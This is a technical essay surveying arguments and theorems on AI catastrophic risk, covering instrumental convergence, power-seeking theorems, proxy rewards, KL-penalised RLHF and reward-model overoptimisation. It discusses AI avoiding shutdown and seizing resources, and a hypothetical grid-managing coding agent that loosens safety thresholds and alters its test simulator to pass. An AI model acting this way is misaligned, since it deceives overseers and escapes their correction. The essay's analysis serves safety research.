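Someone who watched only runs that reached 550 heads would almost never see a dangerous one, and could easily underestimate the risk at 590. The risk rises in the table because heads make a run both successful and dangerous. Difficulty alone doesn't make a goal dangerous. A goal of 600 tails would be as hard as the one in the last row, but none of the successful runs would be dangerous.

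### Why hard goals might call for dangerous plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that plans for hard goals have something dangerous in common. Their *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. They argue that a very capable AI with almost any final goal would do better if it kept running, controlled more resources and faced no rivals. It would also choose plans that are more likely to work, which favours acting fast and leaving few decisions to anyone else. Such an AI would endanger people even if it weren't hostile to them, because people use resources and might switch it off. An AI that cared deeply about people would be an exception.

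The online essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes a similar claim about plans themselves, whatever the goals of the system that produces them. It concerns a plan drawn at random from everything that could be written in a formal language, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer). According to the essay, carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone. In the notation above, the claim is that $P(D\mid G)$ is close to one.

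*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that a general method for getting results takes far fewer bits to describe than human values do. If each extra bit halves a plan's weight, and respecting those values adds, say, 100 bits to a plan's description, then plans that respect them are about $10^{30}$ times rarer than plans that don't.

The weak point of this argument is the base distribution. Nobody plans by drawing random strings, and a model trained on human writing mostly proposes things that people might do. Training could greatly reduce those 100 bits, just as a passage can be far less rare under a trained model than under random typing. A plan can also be harmless without encoding human values. For example, a chess program has no information about human welfare, but it searches only over legal moves.

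Restricting the available plans is therefore another way to lower $P(D\mid G)$. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a path to safety that relies on controlling AIs' options as well as their motivations. Restricting plans is harder for open-ended goals, because no one can list all the permitted moves in advance.

Another philosopher, David Thorstad (2026), argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Nearly every driver needs fuel, but very few would reach their destination sooner by seizing a refinery. Similarly, the weaker claim that resources help with most goals doesn't settle how much a plan would take, or whether taking it from people would be worth the trouble.

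A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also calls its thesis unproven. The open questions it lists include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. This matters for the conditional probability because a plan that provokes a fight the AI loses doesn't belong to $G$. If attempts to seize power usually fail, the plans that succeed will mostly be ones that don't include such an attempt. The argument is therefore much stronger for systems that would win such a fight.

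### What "most goals" means in the power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner and colleagues formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They asked which actions in Markov decision processes are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state for good or move to a hub, from which it can reach any one of nine other states and stay there. A reward function gives each of the ten final states a number. If shutdown has the highest number, swapping its number with that of any other state produces a reward function under which the agent should avoid shutdown. There are nine such swaps, so moving to the hub is the best choice under at least nine times as many reward functions as shutting down is.

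"Most" therefore counts the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Under the general theorem, if the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another, the choice with more options is at least as good for at least half of these reassignments. The paper measures a state's *power* by the average, over reward functions, of the best reward an agent could obtain from that state. If each reward in the example is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the hub's average is 0.9 and shutdown's is 0.5.

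However, designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers among states. If they reward a system for shutting down on request, they deliberately pick from the one-in-ten minority. The theorem describes a base distribution over reward functions, but selection may favour the exceptions. The same objection applies to the argument that danger is rare and to counting arguments over trained models. Keeping nine options open is also very different from taking control away from people.

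Turner later doubted that such results apply to trained systems. The theorem is about policies that maximise reward, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) he argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and needn't produce a system that tries to maximise it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how several theorems from 2015 to 2023, including Turner's, bear on existential risk.

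### Random policies and random objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that acts at random with a capable agent that pursues a random objective. In their model, a true reward $r^*$ scores outcomes by what the designer wants, and the agent maximises a proxy $\hat r$. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

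A policy is *uninformed* if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The paper's example is a humanoid robot run by a neural network with random weights, which falls over and lies there. An uninformed policy is useless but benign, because doing great harm, like doing well, requires knowing how the world works. A coding agent that acted at random in a power company's software would struggle even to get a change accepted. The best average true reward that an uninformed policy can earn is called the *contemporary value*, $V_0$.

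Now suppose a superintelligent robot has full knowledge of its environment and a random reward function, such as an untrained network that scores camera images. It will bring about whatever images happen to score best, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours. The average true reward in this case is the *primordial value*, $\bar V$ (strictly, the average under the best reward function that contains no information about $r^*$ or the environment). The paper treats performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two values.

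The coins show how an indifferent objective can make a rare outcome common. Tossing all 1,000 is like following a random policy, and gives at least 600 heads one time in 7.3 billion. Suppose instead that an agent can set each coin as it likes, and that its objective gives an independent random score to each possible number of heads, from 0 to 1,000. The agent can choose the highest-scoring total directly, however rarely random tosses would produce it. That total is at least 600 about 40% of the time, even though the objective doesn't favour heads.

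The result depends on how the objective describes outcomes. If it gave a random score to each *sequence* of coins instead, the highest-scoring sequence would be an ordinary random one, and the chance of 600 heads would fall back to 1 in 7.3 billion. The paper supports the gap between $V_0$ and $\bar V$ with examples like the robot, but its main theorem assumes the gap rather than proving it.

In practice a proxy isn't random. The paper describes a hypothetical coding agent, a capable one, that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could patch either trick once they noticed it, but it is harder to determine how much they would have to specify in advance to rule out all such tricks.

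### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a lower bound. It uses the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$, the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. A designer who conveys preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. Suppose the agent's average true reward reaches the threshold $V^\dagger$. Suppose also that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. Then

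$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The primordial term $\varepsilon$ is $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an uninformed objective.

The KL divergence on the right is roughly the number of bits it takes to point to a safe outcome. The other factor involves $p_{\text{att}}$, the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over environments. If each safe outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs to list about a million of them before one is likely to be available.

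The paper proves a simple case first. Each outcome is safe with probability $p$, independently of the others. The environment sorts outcomes at random into $L$ groups, and only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so each outcome has attainability $1/L$. The proxy ranks all the outcomes, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one in the attainable group. The ranking therefore determines one pick for each of the $L$ groups.

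1. A pick made without information about the true reward is safe with probability $p$.
2. Raising that probability to $v_i$ in group $i$ takes at least $D(\mathrm{Bern}(v_i)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p))$ bits about the rewards in that group.
3. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group doesn't help with another, and the costs add up.
4. KL divergence is convex, so for a given average level of safety $v$ it is cheapest to make every group equally safe. The total is therefore at least $L$ times $D(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p))$.

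If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants half the picks to be safe, each group requires 2.33 bits, so a thousand groups require 2,330 bits.

The paper concludes that a safe proxy would need a prohibitive amount of information, but the formula gives quite modest figures for many plausible values. With a safety threshold of 0.5:

| Primordial term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
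| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (0.29 megabytes) |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| $10^{-100}$ | 1 in a million | 165 million bits (21 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (0.29 gigabytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | $2.3\times10^{15}$ bits (290 terabytes) |

The amount of information in the first row would fit in a small photo file. But a designer who obtained it by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes would need at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice conveys at most one bit. That would be expensive but possible. The fourth row would require at least 2.3 billion choices. The bound is only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it may still be unsafe.

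Marklund and colleagues get a far larger number for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But writing out an outcome in full can take far more bits than narrowing the possibilities down to safe ones. Writing down a sequence of 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits, but narrowing the possibilities down to sequences with at least 600 heads takes only 33. Narrowing them down to safe records would take a terabyte only if about one record in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ were safe. That may be true if most possible records are meaningless noise, but then a short rule against noise would exclude nearly all the bad ones. The theorem doesn't account for such a rule, because it assumes that the rewards are independent.

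### When outcomes resemble one another

Under independence, an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other, even if their records differ by only one line in a log. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. It divides outcomes into known *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but attainability now means the chance that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a cell.

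They argue that grouping similar outcomes into cells barely helps. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a cell is no more attainable than any one of its members, and the factor of a million or a billion remains. But the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real cases presumably lie in between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

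The bound also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the agent could ask questions afterwards, the designer would need to judge only the outcomes that turned out to be attainable. In the simple case with a million groups, that would reduce the minimum from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits. The paper recommends research on updating the objective in this way, which would have to work before the agent did anything irreversible. It doesn't settle what happens with systems that developers train by reinforcement learning and then deploy without further learning, because these don't explicitly maximise anything once in use.

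### Defining catastrophe

The threshold $V^\dagger$ could lie anywhere between two rather abstract values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose reference points that are easier to interpret. The *baseline value* $V^\emptyset$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent at all, so there is no need to assume that a random agent is harmless. The *orthogonal value* $V^\perp$ is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it is the average true reward of a random trajectory that is independent of $r^*$ and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program describes. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

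$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

This makes catastrophe a matter of degree. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its $\eta$ is close to zero. An agent with $\eta=1$ has destroyed everything that made the existing world better than an arbitrary one.

The paper calculates both values for a 48-by-48 grid. People prefer to be near one square and far from another, and have already brought the world close to the square they prefer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state of the world and 3.7 from the improvements people would make. The orthogonal value is zero. An agent that scored 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic, because it would leave people with half of what they would otherwise have had.

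Another example in the paper is a world in Minecraft, a computer game built from blocks, with a billion cells and 440 types of block. A very short program can fill every cell at random, or fill them all with air. Either way, the player would lose a city they had spent months building, because a program that short could not describe it. The program also could not describe a city that the player would hate, such as the paper's example of one where every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case. This argument is informal, and the authors acknowledge that someone could construct a programming language in which the ideal city had a very short description.

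Under this definition, good outcomes are the rare ones, because a random arrangement of blocks is almost never a city. Once a city exists, though, a random sequence of commands will almost never destroy it. Anyone who claims that danger is improbable therefore has to specify whether they mean among random states of the world or among random actions in a world that is already good.

### Proxies that are almost right

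A proxy may also agree with people almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines when this can happen. It defines a proxy as catastrophic if the average value to people falls to its minimum as the strength of optimisation grows without limit. This must hold for every starting distribution that covers all states and every optimisation method that meets the paper's conditions.

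Suppose a world has finitely many states, and people rate each one between 0 and 1, with not all ratings equal and none equal to 1. Then a proxy can be catastrophic with only one wrong rating. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches. People rate its four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, maximising the proxy leads to the crash. If people rate some states 1, a catastrophic proxy must get all of those ratings wrong and at least one other.

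The theorem becomes more striking but less practical when there are many states. Suppose people rate sequences of 1,000 coin flips, giving all heads a 0 and every other sequence a 0.9, while a proxy gives the same ratings except that it gives all heads a 1. Checking a billion random sequences would have about a 1 in $10^{292}$ chance of revealing the error. But picking the best of $n$ random samples would also be very unlikely to find the all-heads sequence unless $n$ approached $10^{301}$.

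One optimiser in the paper weights each state by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the proxy's rating of that state and $k$ is the strength of optimisation. In the coin example, the bad sequence has even odds at $k\approx 6{,}900$, but a chance of less than 1 in $10^{40}$ at $k=6{,}000$. The theorem covers only the limit as $k$ goes to infinity, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular system is optimised strongly enough for the result to apply.

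A proxy can be tested by checking that it rarely differs from the true value by more than a small tolerance on states sampled from a probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy always passes this test, however strict it is. Roughly, they construct the proxy by adding a very narrow spike to the true value function at the worst state, so random sampling almost never lands on the spike.

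Their remaining result concerns proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. For example, an agent running a restaurant might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It will choose a point where neither can rise without the other falling. Some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome that people value at $\eta$ or less if and only if at least one such point is that bad, which could mean a huge number of meals and no satisfied customers. The agent still won't choose an outcome that is worse on both counts than an available alternative, and they say the conditions for a complete catastrophe are not very natural here.

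These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit this. They call the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability it gives to any particular function depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

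### Limited optimisation

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation, for instance with quantilisers. Marklund and colleagues prove something similar, which they call Goldilocks' law. Let $P_0$ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent picks its policy from the distribution $P$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-D(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

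where $\lambda$ sets the strength of optimisation. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by $e^{\lambda f}$, where $f$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. At $\lambda=0$ the agent follows $P_0$ and earns $V_0$.

The theorem shows that if a designer can convey only $K$ bits, however small $K$ is, there is still some proxy within that limit, and some positive $\lambda$, for which the agent does better on average than $V_0$. It assumes only that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others in the actual environment.

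The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number $c$ and adding independent random noise. A small enough $c$ limits the information in the proxy to $K$ bits or less. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the average true reward at first increases at a rate equal to $c$ times the average variance of true value among the policies in $P_0$. That rate is positive, so a little optimisation helps.

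This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. The improvement could be minute, and the proof assumes noise that doesn't systematically favour harmful outcomes, whereas a real proxy's errors might. With some of the proxies that Khalaf and colleagues trained, for example, the true reward fell as soon as selection began. Designers also can't choose $\lambda$ from Goldilocks' law alone, because the best value depends on the true reward, which they were unable to specify.

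## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base distribution

Developers limit optimisation in much the same way when they train a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model fitted to people's preferences. They subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from the model they started with. Training then tries to maximise

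$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\lambda\,D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $P$ is the base distribution, $Q$ is the distribution after training, $r$ is the reward, and $\lambda$ is the price of each nat of KL divergence. (A larger $\lambda$ means weaker optimisation here, the reverse of its role in Goldilocks' law.) The hope is that the reward model is accurate near the base distribution, and that behaviour which was rare there stays rare.

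### The best policy under a fixed penalty

Let $Z$ be the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ under the base distribution, and define

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{Z}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\lambda\log Z-\lambda D(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$. The first term is the same for every $Q$, and the divergence is zero only when $Q=Q^*$, so $Q^*$ is the best that training could achieve. $Q^*$ has the same exponential reweighting as in Goldilocks' law.

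If the reward lies between 0 and $R$, then $e^{r/\lambda}$ is at most $e^{R/\lambda}$ and $Z$ is at least 1. The amplification of any dangerous set is therefore at most $e^{R/\lambda}$. With $R=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is about 22,000. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.05 squares the bound, to about 485 million.

Suppose a reward gives 1 to any run of a thousand coin flips with at least 600 heads and 0 to the rest. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.1$, the chance of such a run rises from 1 in 7.3 billion to 1 in 330,000. At 0.05 it is 6%, and at 0.04 it is 91%. A small change in the penalty can therefore determine whether a rare behaviour stays rare. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) had trouble setting the penalty in practice. Once their system found a strategy with a high enough reward, a fixed penalty no longer restrained it, but a penalty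 strong enough to restrain it kept it from learning anything.

The ceiling can also be far higher than the true amplification. If the reward is the share of heads, $Q^*$ is a set of biased coins, which land heads 60% of the time when $\lambda\approx0.0025$. The ceiling is then about $e^{400}$, but the true amplification is 3.8 billion, because nearly every run receives a substantial reward, which makes $Z$ enormous.

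The same limit applies to useful behaviour. In *SAGE*, a paper on long chains of reasoning, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a reward that only a rare set of answers can earn. They prove that if the set has base probability $p$, no event's probability can change by more than $(e^{R/\lambda}-1)\,p$. They regard this as a problem because a model can't learn to solve what it almost never solves by chance. As with quantilisers, relaxing the limit enough to make rare successes common also allows dangerous behaviour to become much more likely.

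### What a KL budget allows

Developers often fix the amount of divergence instead of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, for instance by adjusting $\lambda$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Because $\lambda$ can then fall as low as is necessary to reach the target, nobody can state the ceiling $e^{R/\lambda}$ in advance.

The worst case is still easy to calculate. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from $\delta$ to $p$ is to multiply all the outcomes in it by one factor and all other outcomes by another. This costs

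$$p\log\frac{p}{\delta}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\delta}.$$

For the coins, a KL divergence of 1 nat is enough to raise the chance of 600 heads to 5.3%, nearly 400 million times its original value. The log-ratio for the dangerous runs is almost 20 nats, but KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the new distribution, and only about 5% of runs in that distribution are dangerous.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, compared this with a budget measured in chi-squared divergence,

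$$\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)^2,$$

which squares the ratios and so punishes very large ones much more. His Lemma 4.6 considers one rare action with probability $\delta$ and several common actions that share the rest equally. As $\delta$ shrinks, a fixed KL budget allows the rare action a probability of order $1/\log(1/\delta)$, while a fixed chi-squared budget allows only order $\sqrt\delta$.

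| Change to the coins | Divergence from fair coins | Chance of at least 600 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6, scored by heads | KL of 0.96 nats | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Best penalised policy when the reward is the number of heads | KL of 1 nat | 1 in 2 million |
| Worst case for a chi-squared budget | Chi-squared of 1 | 1 in 85,000 |
| Worst case for a KL budget | KL of 1 nat | 1 in 19 |

Three of these rows have almost the same KL divergence, but their risks differ by a factor of more than 60 million. A developer can therefore infer very little about rare events from how many nats a system has moved from its base distribution. Best-of-6 is the safest because it can't make any outcome more than six times as likely.

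Making a behaviour rarer in the base distribution also adds little protection under a KL budget. A run of 1,000 heads has a base probability of $2^{-1000}$, but a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat can still produce it with a probability of about 1 in 690. A chi-squared budget of 1 would limit that probability to about $2^{-500}$.

A system reaches these worst cases only if its reward singles out the dangerous outcomes. If the reward merely increases with the number of heads, most of the shift away from the base distribution is towards ordinary runs with slightly more heads, as in the table's second row.

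### Training on successes

Russo studied chi-squared divergence because of a common training method called *success conditioning*. A developer collects a model's attempts at a task, keeps those that succeeded, and trains the model to imitate them. If $Q_0(s,a)$ is the chance of eventual success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_0(s)$ is the average chance from that state, exact imitation changes the probability of the action from $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ to

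$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q_0(s,a)}{V_0(s)}.$$

He proves that this policy maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on chi-squared divergence. The limit equals the variation in success rates among the model's own actions, measured as the squared ratio of the rates' standard deviation to their mean, so nobody chooses it.

In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the model starts by choosing between them at random. After success conditioning, it chooses the better option 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. Russo concludes that the exact method never lowers the success rate, and that its failures are easy to see because the model hardly changes.

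The chi-squared limit can still allow a dangerous action to become much more likely. If only one action in a million ever succeeds, the limit is 999,999, and that action becomes a million times more likely even if it is dangerous.

The guarantee also does not cover a poor definition of success. Russo simulates 100 options, 99 of which have an average reward of 0.5 and very erratic outcomes, while one reliably earns about 0.9. Counting any reward above a fairly high threshold as success picks out the reliable option and works better than using the plain reward. If the threshold is higher still, the erratic options supply most of the successes, and training on those successes lowers the average reward.

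### Rewards with extreme errors

The first careful measurements of how far a penalised system can go before its reward misleads it came from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to each method, the gold score followed

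$$d\,(a-bd)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning.}$$

They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n=60{,}000$.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the training early, although the paper warns that this result may depend on the settings used. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and the paper advises against using KL to compare different methods.

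If the proxy were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true value would always increase with the proxy score, though more slowly. Since the true value falls, the errors must either have a different distribution or be larger where the true value is low.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, examines how the errors in a proxy reward are distributed. It writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. It proves that if $U$ is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from that distribution is arbitrarily small.

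The construction takes outcomes whose reward exceeds a high threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. They then add at least about $c$ to the average. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)},$$

which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, because the tail probability of a heavy-tailed reward falls more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x\ge1$, so that it averages 1.5. Rewards above 1,000 then occur one time in a billion. Making them occur 1% of the time raises the average to 16.5, with a KL divergence from the base distribution of 0.15 nats. Making rewards above a million occur one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average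 by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

If the true value has light tails, a policy this close to the base distribution can't change the average true value much, so the proxy reward rises sharply while people gain nothing. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this loss of all benefit, not to harm. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the base distribution contains very rare but extremely harmful outcomes, some policies almost indistinguishable from it have arbitrarily large average harm.

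With light-tailed and independent errors, the results are much better. Since $e^{(V+X)/\lambda}=e^{V/\lambda}e^{X/\lambda}$, the best penalised policy reweights the true value exactly as it would if there were no error at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as the penalty falls, if the true value has no upper bound. (The tails must fall faster than every exponential. With a tail that is exactly exponential, no best policy exists once $\lambda$ is small enough.)

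This result requires the error to be independent of the true value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is a standard normal variable. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero for every true value, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the average true value of the selected answers approaches 1 rather than infinity. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but mediocre answers with higher true values are more likely to pass a high threshold.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence between error and true value explains the falling scores that Gao and colleagues observed.

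### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia-1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 answers written by Llama-7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

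Samples reveal little about the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring text by changing tokens step by step. The best sequence they found was almost as improbable as random typing, with a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the chat model, or 14.5 bits per token. Its reward was only two or three points above average. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead choose only from the top 1 in 600,000 ordinary answers.

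So a KL penalty would discourage that exploit, mainly because the text is gibberish. An exploit written in fluent language could be far less rare. If it had the same 33 bits of rarity as the coins, a policy could use it 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out much better exploits.

Bounding the reward removes heavy tails but can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward to a fixed range, the agent is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

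Best-of-n is less vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that best-of-n raises the average proxy reward by at most order $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$ if the reward's tail probability falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to a change of scale. A $\theta$ below 1 allows a heavy tail. For a reward that exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt x}$, the average is 2 for one sample, 58 for the best of 1,000, and 209 for the best of a million. A KL budget alone would not limit this average.

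Their theorem doesn't cover even heavier tails, such as the $1/x^3$ example, but the cap on amplification does. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, so the average of a reward that is never negative can't exceed $n$ times its average under the base distribution.

These limits apply to the proxy reward and don't show that best-of-n finds good answers. Kwa and colleagues also studied a system that accepts only answers above some proxy score. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of accepted answers approaches that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because the system ends up selecting only for error.

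### Penalties other than KL

Zhang and colleagues recommend the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as the order goes to infinity the measure approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. Higher orders therefore give more weight to whatever the new policy has amplified most. For the coins, a budget of 1 nat allows the following worst cases:

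| Order | Highest possible chance of at least 600 heads |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 1 in 19 |
| 2 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 12 million |
| 10 | 1 in 310 million |
| Infinite | 1 in 2.7 billion |

A budget of infinite order imposes the same kind of cap as a quantiliser. *Total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any event, is a worse constraint than KL. A limit of 5% would allow any event to gain five percentage points, however improbable it was before. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, which is what a developer who distrusts the proxy wants to prevent.

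The best policy also changes with the penalty. Under a chi-squared limit, the best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by an amount proportional to $r-t$ if the reward $r$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and by zero otherwise. Above the threshold, this weight therefore grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues note that chi-squared preference optimisation, a 2025 training method, uses the same reweighting.

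The experiments tested the penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the "gold" standard. To create heavy tails, they raised each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, so the ranking of answers stayed the same. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed during training, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it usually rose and levelled off.

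In a second experiment, the extreme rewards came from the reward model itself. The system learned to produce strings of tokens that a Skywork reward model scored too highly, including meaningless ones. With the KL penalty, a separate reward model's score for the decoded text again rose and then fell. With the penalties of orders 2 and 4, it levelled off.

These results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty's shape. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for every order, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same change. The Rényi runs may therefore have done better partly because their penalty was stronger. Both experiments also measured quality with another reward model rather than with human judgments.

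### When the base distribution is a learned imitation

Developers can measure divergence only from a model trained to predict the people whose behaviour they trust, not from the people themselves. Cohen and colleagues argue that this substitution removes much of the penalty's protection.

KL divergence isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third but very far from each other. Suppose people never perform some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. The people's divergence from the imitator is then only a millionth of a nat, so training barely corrects the error. A system allowed 1 nat of divergence from the imitator can perform the action almost 10% of the time, which makes its divergence from the people infinite.

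As with quantilisers that imitate people, some of the spread in the imitator's predictions reflects its own uncertainty, which is greatest in new situations, so the imitator isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In its prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. Let $\xi$ be this imitator and $h$ the history so far. Let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time, $U$ the proxy objective, and $v$ any value below the best achievable one. $K(\cdot)$ stands for the length of the shortest program that computes something. Their theorem states that some policy $\pi$ achieves more than $v$ and has a divergence, in bits and up to a constant factor, of at most

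$$D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big),$$

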